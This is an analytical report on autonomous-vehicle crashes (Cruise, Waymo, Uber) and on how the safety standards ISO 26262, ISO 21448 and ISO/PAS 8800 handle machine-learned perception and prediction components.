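According to Cummings, the software misjudged the bus's position because a model used the dimensions of an ordinary bus, whereas Cruise said the software misjudged the bus's motion. Her explanation also conflicts with Cruise's statement that the software had information about the bus's joint, and only hers includes rejected lidar measurements. She attributed the explanation to Cruise, but it is in neither of the company's two published accounts. She may have heard a version at NHTSA that Cruise never published. In both her explanation and Cruise's, the software relied on a model's estimate over direct evidence about the part of the bus nearest to the car.

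If Cummings is right, the crash is a clear example of a learned component failing on something unfamiliar. In Cruise's account, the cause was an assumption that the bus's two joined sections would keep moving together. A network could have learned that assumption, but an engineer could equally have written it as a rule, and Cruise did not disclose which. Cruise's account deserves more weight because the company had the car's recordings and described the sequence in detail, though it also had an interest in making the error look rare. It wrote that its cars encountered similar buses every day and that a software release on 12 January had introduced the fault. Both points count against the idea that the bus was simply unfamiliar.

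### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

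The Cruise car tracked the woman, with a clear view of her, for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. While she was crossing the Cruise car's lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that accelerating towards her left less time to react to a surprise, and that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane. The software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one.

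After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Immediate braking would still have prevented contact at that point. About half a second later, the system, having detected occupied space in front of the car, sent commands to steer and brake. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.

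A twentieth of a second later, the car moved off again. Cruise had programmed its cars to either stay put or pull over after a collision, depending on its severity, the point of impact and who was involved. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November, states that the software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Exponent also found an error in the car's estimate of its location, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping against her body, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

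Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them to check. The company could have chosen to make it wait without a better detector. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Learned prediction affected how fast the car approached, and weak tracking delayed its braking, but the dragging resulted from a programmed response that relied on an incorrect description of the collision.

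Cruise estimated that this software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such collisions would be rare for a small fleet. But Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that mileage the same rate would produce between one collision every nine months and about three every quarter.

Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators the next day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings but did not point out the dragging.

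### Waymo and the towed pickup truck, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving in the shared turning lane, with the pickup angled partly into the Waymo car's lane. The Waymo system detected the pickup but, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), may have predicted its motion incorrectly because the pickup was not directly behind the tow truck. The front left of the car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

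Two human drivers might also misjudge an odd load, but two cars with the same software would be more likely to make the same mistake within minutes of each other. Waymo began installing a correction on 20 December and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January.

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so it is unclear from the filing whether the prediction was learned. Learned prediction is the most likely explanation for a system of that generation. Vehicles normally move roughly in the direction they face or along their lane, and recorded traffic would contain few examples of one travelling backwards at a constant angle.

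### Waymo and the child in Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8.30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March, gives preliminary findings from video. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and quickly crossed the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, but it hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries.

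The car evidently detected something in time to brake before the impact. Waymo said its system had detected the child and slowed the car (The Washington Times, 2026). The NTSB has not published the detection time or determined a probable cause, so the system may still have detected the child late.

The car's speed may matter more. The crash happened in a 25-mile-per-hour zone, only about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour school zone. In the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened its own investigation, NHTSA asks whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the time of day, the nearby school and the presence of children. A small difference in speed can matter at such short distances. If a car braking from 15 miles per hour stops just in time, a car that starts braking equally hard from 17 at the same point will still be moving at 8 miles per hour when it reaches the place where the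 first car stopped. It is unclear whether driving at 15 would have prevented this collision, because NTSB has not published how far away the girl was when the car began to brake.

If perception worked as Waymo described, any fault lay in choosing that speed beside a row of stopped cars at school drop-off time. The published findings do not show whether a learned planner, a written speed rule or a combination of the two made that choice.

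### Learned parts, written rules and company decisions

These six crashes provide mixed evidence for the claim, often made by critics of self-driving cars, that learned components fail in ways that rule-based software does not.

| Crash | Error in the software | How it affected the car's movement | Main source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Changing classification | Lost history, then delayed and limited braking | Written rules and company decisions |
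| Cruise, left turn | Wrong prediction of a right turn | Emergency stop in a junction | Probably learned prediction |
| Cruise, bus | Wrong estimate of the rear section's position or motion | Late braking | Disputed |
| Cruise, dragging | Lost tracking and a misread collision | Automatic pull-over with a person underneath | Programmed response and company decisions |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Wrong prediction of motion | Drove into the pickup | Probably learned prediction |
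| Waymo, Santa Monica | None established | Struck the child despite braking | Not yet determined |

The left turn and towed pickup cases support the claim, provided that the predictions were learned. Two other cases depended mainly on written rules or company decisions. The bus case would also support the claim if Cummings's account is correct, but it is unclear whether it would under Cruise's account. It is also unclear whether the Santa Monica case supports the claim.

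Even the two supporting cases are weaker than they look, because the failures do not seem unique to learned components. A programmer could easily have written a rule that vehicles in a right-turn lane turn right, or that a vehicle moves in the direction it faces, and either rule would have produced a similar mistake.

The Uber crash in Tempe suggests that written rules around a learned component can fail because the component's output varies, even if each rule seems sensible on its own. The software classified the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn, though nobody had programmed it to do so. The rule that discarded her tracking history would have done little harm if the labels had been stable, and Uber introduced the braking delay because it did not trust the system's alarms. Engineers could have repaired the failure by improving the classifier or by keeping the history,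 and keeping the history was probably the easier change to check.

Six well-documented crashes are also a poor sample of all crashes. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information from 970 California crash reports filed by manufacturers. Rear-end crashes involving a stopped automated car were the largest group, at 27.4 per cent. The reports scored 0.97 on average for basic context but only 0.48 for details of how the road users interacted, so they are little help in tracing a crash to a particular part of the software.

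Of the investigation reports and recall filings on the six crashes, only Exponent's report on the dragging is known to identify a specific component as learned. That component correctly predicted that the woman would leave the Cruise car's lane before the car reached her.

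## Malfunction and functional insufficiency

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without one. A neural network's mistakes do not clearly fall under either standard, and which one is applied affects what the manufacturer has to do.

### Faults in hardware and software

When a computer can apply a car's brakes, a short circuit or programming mistake can cause unintended braking. ISO 26262, which addresses such faults, was first published in 2011 as an adaptation of the general industrial standard IEC 61508. The current edition dates from December 2018. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when it has no fault.

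A random hardware failure happens when, for example, a solder joint cracks or a stray particle flips a bit in a memory chip. Nobody can predict which car will have one, but engineers can estimate how often they will happen across many cars, so ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for them. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design or manufacturing, such as a programmer typing "less than" where the design specified "greater than". Every copy of the software contains that mistake and fails the same way whenever the same circumstances arise. Because software doesn't wear out, engineers can't estimate a comparable failure rate from its parts. ISO 26262 instead controls systematic failures by requiring reviews, tests and records throughout development.

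### From a hazard to an integrity level

Before anyone designs a circuit, engineers define the system they are studying, list the ways its malfunctions could affect the car's movement, and consider each of these hazards in a range of driving situations. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) followed these steps for NHTSA in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*. They identified nine hazards and built 201 driving situations from combinations of speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians.

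The engineers then give each hazard three ratings in each situation.

| Rating | What it measures | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | How badly people would be hurt | S0 no injuries; S1 light or moderate; S2 severe, survival probable; S3 life-threatening or fatal |
| Exposure (E) | How likely the car is to be in that situation | E0 incredible; E1 very low; E2 low; E3 medium; E4 high |
| Controllability (C) | How easily people could still avoid the harm | C0 controllable in general; C1 simply controllable; C2 normally controllable; C3 difficult or impossible to control |

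Exposure measures how common the driving situation is and does not include the probability that a part will fail.

A lookup table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. Adding the three class numbers gives the same result: a total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a zero in any rating, means "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary quality control is enough. Engineers assign the hazard the highest ASIL it reaches in any situation and write a matching safety goal, such as preventing unintended braking. A potentially fatal hazard can still be rated QM if the situation is rare and easy to control, but Becker and colleagues stress that this does not make the hazard any less severe.

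### Unwanted full braking on a motorway

If a faulty brake controller applies full braking at 70 miles per hour in motorway traffic, a lorry could hit the car from behind and kill the people in it, so severity is S3. Becker and colleagues rated a situation E4 if it could plausibly take up more than 10 per cent of driving time, and motorway driving meets that threshold for many people.

If the driver of a car following one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car will still hit the one in front at a closing speed of about 27 miles per hour. A lorry brakes less sharply and would hit harder. The driver of the faulty car cannot release brakes that the controller is holding on. Controllability is therefore C3, which brings the total to 10 and the rating to ASIL D. Becker and colleagues reached the same level for unintended deceleration.

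The ratings depend on judgement. An analyst who thought that most following drivers would avoid the crash would choose C2, and the hazard would drop to ASIL C. Becker and colleagues disagreed in this way about unintended acceleration at high speed in heavy traffic. One analyst rated it C2 and another C3, and they published an ASIL of C with a note that they had not reached consensus. The level also depends on which system the engineers are studying. The analysts gave unintended swerving only ASIL B for the brakes because they assumed that the steering would still work.

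The next step is to trace the possible causes. For unintended braking, Becker and colleagues listed short circuits, corrupted software and errors in the logic that settles conflicting commands. They found 86 ways to fail and 195 potential faults across the whole braking system, and wrote 198 functional safety requirements. They excluded failures in other vehicle systems that might send the brakes an incorrect request. If a perception network misclassifies a shadow as a pedestrian and requests full braking, the brakes that carry out the request have not malfunctioned.

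### What each level requires

The ASIL determines how reliable the hardware must be and how thoroughly engineers must develop and check the software. The table gives some of the best-known requirements in the hardware and software parts of ISO 26262. The hardware requirements are recommendations at ASIL B.

| Requirement | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failures that violate the safety goal, per hour | No target | Below 1 in 10 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Below 1 in 100 million |
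| Share of hardware failures that must be harmless alone or covered by a safety mechanism | No target | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Highly recommended coverage in software tests | Every statement | Every statement and branch | Every branch | Every branch, and every condition within each decision |

If a million cars each ran for 400 hours a year, the ASIL D limit would allow up to four such hardware failures a year across the fleet. Software has no equivalent figure. A company that leaves out a highly recommended method has to justify its choice.

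*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists the other evidence that ISO 26262 requires for software, including written safety requirements, tests of each unit and of the assembled program, control of changes, and reasons to trust the development tools. The ASIL also determines how independent the checkers must be. At ASIL D, the person who assesses functional safety must be independent of the department that developed the product.

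Coverage tests find mistakes in hand-written code because different inputs send the program down different branches. A typical perception network, however, performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image. Running it on one picture of an empty road could therefore execute nearly every statement in the program, and the developer would have high coverage without having tested the network on any images of pedestrians.

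### Records an outsider can check

ISO 26262 appeals to regulators because even an auditor who could not design a braking system can trace a hazard through the safety goal, requirements, code and test results, and check for gaps. ISO describes some of the requirements as a way for an organisation to demonstrate its capability. The process also scales effort to harm, so a company works hardest on faults that could kill people in common situations and need not apply the same rigour to the radio as to the brakes. NHTSA commissioned the braking study under a research programme whose aims included strengthening voluntary standards and exploring possible minimum safety requirements.

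*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the cost of functional safety comes from engineering activities such as failure analysis, documentation and audits, but it gives no measured costs. Companies can also complete the paperwork without doing the engineering well. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a presentation by the British vehicle engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, reported "tick box" mentalities in an industry with nearly 20 years' experience of the standard.

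An auditor can easily see that a hazard analysis exists, but may not notice what it omits. Becker and colleagues left visibility out of their 201 situations, which was reasonable because they assumed the car was already braking. If a team reused their list for a pedestrian detector, its records would look complete but would not cover darkness or fog.

### Controllability without a driver

A driver's ability to step in can lower an ASIL. A potentially fatal hazard in an everyday situation is ASIL B if the driver can easily control it and ASIL D if nobody can. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm expect automation to raise the ASIL of some systems because it leaves drivers less able to step in (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026).

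The simplest response is to rate every hazard in a driverless taxi C3. The resulting classifications would still range from QM to ASIL D, because severity and exposure would vary. But this would ignore what people outside the car could do. Becker and colleagues, working from the first edition, quote a definition of controllability that covers the "persons involved", including passengers and people nearby. A cyclist who can easily steer around a stopped taxi has some control over that hazard.

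Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, quote a narrower definition that mentions only the driver. Their paper, published in June, proposes to supplement controllability with two other ratings. Transferability measures how reliably the car can hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state in time, without creating a new hazard. Its classes run from T0, a seamless handover, to T3, where no usable backup exists. Predictability measures how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do, from P0 (the best) to P3. The paper combines them as follows:

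combined class = the smaller of 3 and (T + penalty)

The penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A driverless lorry that can reliably pull onto the hard shoulder is T1. If its movements are also easy to anticipate, the penalty is 0 and the combined class is 1, comparable to C1. If roadworks close the shoulder and the lorry can only stop in its lane, transferability falls to T2 and the combined class rises to 2. Shinde and colleagues would have the company record this difference between the backup it designed and the one the lorry can achieve. The company would then have to qualify its claim, gather more evidence or remove such roads from the ODD.

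The proposal would expose a weak backup that looks strong in a design document, but its formula is only illustrative, and Shinde and colleagues have not tested it against accident data. They also leave the proposal's effect on the ASIL unclear. They write that the combined class would supplement the official controllability rating without relaxing the ASIL, but they also want it to inform that rating, and a better rating lowers the ASIL. ISO 26262 normally rates a hazard before giving credit for the system's own safety mechanisms, which include backup systems. Shinde and colleagues partly address this by forbidding companies to count the same backup both in the rating and as a safety measure.

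A backup can take over only if something detects that it is needed. If the network misses a pedestrian and classifies the road as clear with high confidence, there may be nothing to trigger the backup.

### Harm without a malfunction

A team can follow ISO 26262 perfectly and still produce a network that misses a pedestrian wearing reflective strips. This can happen even when the chips meet their failure targets, the code matches its design, the training program runs as planned, and the finished network reaches the car uncorrupted. Such a car has none of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. ISO (2022) explains that the standard "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it.

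ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses hazards of this sort. It applies to Levels 1 to 5 and to emergency systems such as automatic braking, but excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. Engineers often call the subject SOTIF. The standard's central term is functional insufficiency, which has two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the designers told the system to do, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody included. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor with too short a range.

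An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition, some particular feature of a driving situation, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the system's poor recognition is the performance insufficiency. The effect on the driver behind is the same as if a short circuit had caused the braking, as in the motorway example, but engineers would analyse the two causes under different standards.

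Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of a learned component that ISO 26262 would treat as QM. A Level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways, and a network judges whether the car is on one. On a similar road beside a motorway, the network could wrongly make the feature available. The hazard is rated S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so it receives no ASIL. Under ISO 21448, any hazard with severity and controllability ratings above zero needs further evaluation, even if the situation is rare. Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the example that the remaining risk is too high. The example shows how a hazard could escape scrutiny under ISO 26262, but not how often that happens.

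ISO 21448 has no counterpart to the ASIL. The company sets an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres, and then a validation target, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples use X and Y in place of actual numbers.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples here are for a pedestrian detector.

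| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult in ordinary clothes by day, whom the detector finds in every test | Area 2: a person in reflective strips, whom the detector misses in tests |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an untested costume that the detector would recognise | Area 3: an untested costume that the detector would miss |

The developer tries to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. If the makers of the Honda and the Mazda did not know about the reflective strips, the IIHS tests moved that scenario from area 3 to area 2. Retraining could move it to area 1, but only if new tests confirm that the detector now finds the strips. The developer could also restrict where and when the system operates.

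Area 3 is the hardest to deal with. Becker and colleagues could list 195 potential faults in a braking system because it has a limited number of parts, but nobody can list everything that might appear in a street. Developers look for unknown hazards through driving, simulation and analysis of how their sensors and algorithms might fail, but they cannot inspect a scenario they have not thought of. The 2022 edition added a section on monitoring vehicles after release, which allows for the possibility that some hazards will first appear on public roads.

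A company may also be tempted to present a known hazard as an unknown one. When NHTSA told developers in July 2026 that emergency scenes were not rare or extreme cases, it in effect placed them in area 2, which covers known hazardous scenarios. On that view, the Zoox vehicle that drove into smoke failed to handle a foreseeable scenario.

### The articulated bus under both standards

It can be hard to choose between the two standards, as with the Cruise car that hit a bus in March 2023. By Cruise's account, the software predicted that the rear of the bus would keep following the front section, which was hidden from view. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes the defect as an inaccurate prediction of how articulated vehicles move in certain rare circumstances, and reports 300 affected systems. An engineer could classify this defect as either a fault or a functional insufficiency.

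The mistake looks like a systematic fault because it entered with the 12 January release and was present in every copy of the software. ISO 26262's change-control rules are meant to catch such mistakes, and a test with a bus that pulls out and then slows down might have caught this one. If Cruise had a written requirement that the car respond to the nearest visible part of the vehicle ahead, the software violated it.

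The error was arguably a functional insufficiency, because no part broke and the software may have done exactly what its designers intended. The assumption that a bus's two sections will move together is reasonable, and it caused a crash only when the rear section hid the front one and the bus then slowed. Those circumstances are a good example of a triggering condition. The designers had apparently not specified what the car should do when the visible section contradicted the prediction for the hidden one, which would be an insufficiency of specification.

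Whether the error was a malfunction or a functional insufficiency depends on Cruise's written requirements, which it did not publish. Without them, functional insufficiency seems the better description of the error itself, although the January release also suggests a weakness in how Cruise tested changes. The two classifications lead to different follow-up work, and Cruise had good reason to do both kinds. A team looking for a fault would ask which review or test should have stopped the January release, while one looking for an insufficiency would check other vehicles in which one section can block the view of another, such as trams and lorries with trailers.

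### Is a badly trained weight a fault?

Problems with a network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, are also classified by their cause. If a stray particle changes a weight in the car's memory, that is a random hardware fault. If the plan called for night images but a bug in the training program discarded them, that is a systematic fault. If the program worked but nobody thought to collect night images, that is a functional insufficiency. The bug and the oversight could produce the same weights, so an inspector who examined only the finished network could not tell which had happened.

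Some cases fall between malfunction and functional insufficiency. Suppose the instructions say to label every pedestrian, but the labellers overlook 2 per cent of them. These omissions resemble a fault because they depart from the instructions, but any developer who uses human labellers expects some errors and may have planned for them.

Every training error could reasonably be called a systematic fault. A trained network normally makes the same mistake each time it receives the same input, every car with that network shares the mistake, and only a design change will remove it, all of which are characteristics of a systematic failure. ISO concedes that "one could interpret" functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps the two categories separate because they need different measures.

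The argument against treating every perception error as a fault is that a fault is a departure from what the designers intended, and nobody specifies the value of an individual weight. Every perception network misses some pedestrians, so if every miss were a fault, every network would always be faulty and the term would no longer help engineers decide what to fix. Classifying errors by their cause avoids this problem but gives companies an incentive to write vague requirements. A developer who requires the network to detect 99.9 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres has a fault on record if it detects only 99 per cent, but could more easily call the same result a limitation if the requirement were "reliable detection".

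ISO describes ISO/PAS 8800 as covering both the insufficient performance and the malfunctioning behaviour of AI. In *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions expected the third edition to adapt the software requirements to machine learning, and HORIBA MIRA said that edition would probably be published in the last quarter of 2027. Until then, a company that applies ISO 26262 alone can treat a missed pedestrian as outside the standard's scope if the network was built and trained as planned.

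## Specifying what a learned component must do

An auditor can call a missed pedestrian a fault only if the network broke a written requirement. Checking software against its requirements, as ISO 26262 demands, works well for a brake controller. The controller might be required to bring brake pressure to zero within a tenth of a second of the driver releasing the pedal, and a tester can check that from any starting pressure. But a pedestrian detector turns millions of pixel values into an answer, and nobody knows how to write down which values should produce the answer "pedestrian".

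### No complete definition of a pedestrian

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) sets out this objection in detail and credits the underlying point to Spanfelner and colleagues, who raised it about driver assistance in 2012. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component's behaviour completely and trace it back to the hazards. Developers of a network replace that specification, which would cover every possible input, with training data, which covers only its own examples. If none of the examples shows a person in a wheelchair, the developer has neither a written rule for that case nor an example of the right answer.

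Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried partial definitions of a pedestrian. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this definition leaves out someone who uses a wheelchair, has one arm, or has their head hidden behind a sign. A rule that pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall excludes most lorries but includes dogs and dustbins. A program that applied the first definition would also need definitions of "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, which raises the same problem again.

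Engineers can still state the general requirement to identify pedestrians, trace it to a hazard, and specify what the training data should contain. Some safety requirements may not need machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with detecting any obstacle within that distance. They believe engineers could fully specify the second requirement and program it by hand using lidar or radar. This is a little optimistic, since someone would still have to decide whether smoke counts as an obstacle. Salay and Czarnecki propose a decision gate that allows machine learning only if ordinary programming can't meet the requirement.

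Even a clear requirement may be impossible to meet every time. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They imagine a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and estimate the distance to within 1 metre. Intensive testing will always reveal violations, so they consider ISO 26262's principle of resolving every known error unsuitable for perception.

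### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

In their 2017 study, Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in the software part of ISO 26262, of which 34 apply to individual units of software. They sorted these 34 into three groups. Some can be used on a network unchanged, such as testing with values at the edge of the permitted range. Others need adapting, such as walk-throughs, in which reviewers read the code line by line. About 40 per cent do not apply, such as the rule against using one variable name for two purposes. Many of the highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged were for the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

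In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki went through every requirement in the software part and counted 83 methods. They then estimated how many could still be used if engineers had no specification, or if they had one but could not interpret the software's inner workings. They gave highly recommended methods double weight and averaged the results over the four ASILs. Verification here means checking the design and code by inspection or analysis.

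| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A typical perception network has both problems, so fewer methods would still apply than either row suggests. The percentages rest on the researchers' own judgement of each method in the 2011 edition. They also measure how much of the standard applies, not how much safety is lost. Having no use for a rule about variable names does not make a network more dangerous, but the loss of line-by-line inspection matters a great deal.

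Both studies recommended adapting the standard. The 2017 paper suggested describing techniques by their purpose, such as making software clearer to reviewers, so that developers of neural networks could find their own equivalents. It also recommended redundant detectors for high ASILs, because better training data alone was unlikely to reduce errors enough. The 2018 report proposed replacing the complete specification with the strongest partial specification engineers can write and a separate specification of the data.

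A partial specification might require that moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right, or adding snow to the scene, not change the network's output. Developers can use such rules to generate extra training images, to test the finished network, or to check its output while the car is driving. The rules need to be written carefully, since one that limits pedestrians' height to 8 feet would reject a street performer on stilts.

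The 2017 paper also advised that ISO 26262 should allow learning only inside separate components and should not encourage end-to-end networks. Such a network may have no separate pedestrian output, so it is unclear where a requirement about detecting pedestrians would apply.

### ISO/PAS 8800's answer

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, follows much of this advice and includes an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. ISO says in the introduction that it is "not possible" to prescribe detailed processes or product characteristics that would make the risk acceptably low, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes fast. Each developer must instead write an assurance argument, a form of safety case, for the AI in its project. The other standards still cover hazard analysis, so a team already has safety requirements for the AI when it starts applying ISO/PAS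 8800.

| Stage | What the developer must do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Define the inputs the AI must handle, trace each requirement to a safety need or a cause of error, and report where the AI falls short | Input definition, safety requirements, list of known weaknesses |
| Design | Justify the choice of AI method and add measures that reduce errors or limit their effects | Architecture, development process, trained network |
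| Data | Specify the data, look for gaps that could lead to unsafe errors, and trace data requirements to safety requirements | Data specification and safety analysis |
| Verification and validation | Test the network alone and inside the larger system, with a pass mark for every test | Test reports |
| Operation | Collect data from the road and periodically re-evaluate the argument | Field data, updated argument |

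The stages form a loop. Abbaspour and colleagues note that the recommended inputs to the requirements include weaknesses found while the system was in use. A team that discovered a problem with reflective strips would therefore add a requirement about clothing, then a data requirement, then new tests.

ISO/PAS 8800 offers a reasonable answer to the specification problem, though it does not supply the missing definition. The developer limits how often the network may be wrong, lists the conditions in which the limit applies, and argues that the data represent those conditions. An auditor can check each step, but the result depends on the limits and conditions the developer chooses.

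### A stop-sign detector, step by step

In January 2025, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which takes a camera-based stop-sign detector through one pass of the life cycle. Hawkins works on safety cases at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's.

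The process starts with a limit on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, although Hawkins does not give the number. Engineers combine it with the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the car needs before it acts, and its worst-case braking. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

- The network must correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
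- When there is no stop sign, it must report none in more than 99 per cent of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A requirement on a network can't be judged apart from the system around it. At ten frames a second, a detector that barely met the false-detection limit would report a nonexistent stop sign about every ten seconds. The limit makes sense only if other software waits for several detections or checks the car's location before stopping the car.

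Hawkins then replaces the three measures with one score, mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the detector finds more of the real signs, reports fewer false ones, and draws boxes that better match the labels. The network must score at least 0.90 across different amounts of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. Hawkins notes that the developer has to justify 0.90 by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements, but the use case does not include that demonstration. Showing this would be difficult because two detectors can have the same score while one misses more signs and the other reports more false ones.

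The next step is to specify the data. Images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs found on British roads. Each labelled box must contain the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. Every kind of sign must appear equally often, and the images must cover every feasible combination of weather and other conditions.

The example then uses about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, taken on German roads. The developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use, but Hawkins does not mention adding British signs that are missing from German roads. The developers also merge several rare wildlife warnings into one category to balance the number of images per category, and generate artificial images because too few show heavy rain. Even so, the data could hardly cover all 1,728 combinations of the six conditions. Some combinations are impossible, but one image of each possible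 combination for each of the 43 signs would take up to about 74,000 images.

The developers build the detector by retraining a network previously used in an autonomous truck. They produce many candidates, discard those that fail the requirements on internal test images, and choose the one with the best balance between missed and false signs. People who did not work on the detector then assemble a separate set of verification images, including hard cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. If that is not enough, the developers can improve the network or ask for the car's ODD to exclude thicker fog. Hawkins does not convert 0.5 into metres of visibility, which the car would need to recognise when the fog was too thick.

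### Data as a specification

A team's data specification partly determines what the network will treat as a pedestrian. If the labelling instructions leave out people on scooters, training will discourage the network from reporting them. Reviewers can read the instructions and challenge them, which they can't do with the network's weights. But a dataset can satisfy its specification and still have obvious gaps.

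*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that works only in simulation. Its developers were unusually open, publishing its requirements, data and safety case. One requirement was that the images include every type of pedestrian expected in the ODD. The developers met it with eight simulated figures in 4,928 scenarios, varying the figures' speed, direction and distance. Other requirements called for fair representation by age and gender, but the data included no girls or female road workers because the simulator's catalogue had none, a limitation the developers acknowledged. They had also restricted the ODD to clear daylight on rural roads with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, a simplification that carmakers cannot make for city streets.

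### Who chooses the thresholds

ISO/PAS 8800 has about sixteen pages on data but only about one on designing metrics and thresholds, plus an annex on common metrics. Werling and colleagues call this its main gap. The document assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI, but Werling and colleagues argue that existing standards do not explain how to do that for Level 3 systems.

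Specifying what a learned component must do is easier for driver assistance. In one example, a lane-keeping system has a simple limit on how hard it can steer, so a driver can correct most mistakes. A company could then accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours and check that rate on the road. Without an attentive driver, the acceptable failure rate is far lower and much harder to demonstrate.

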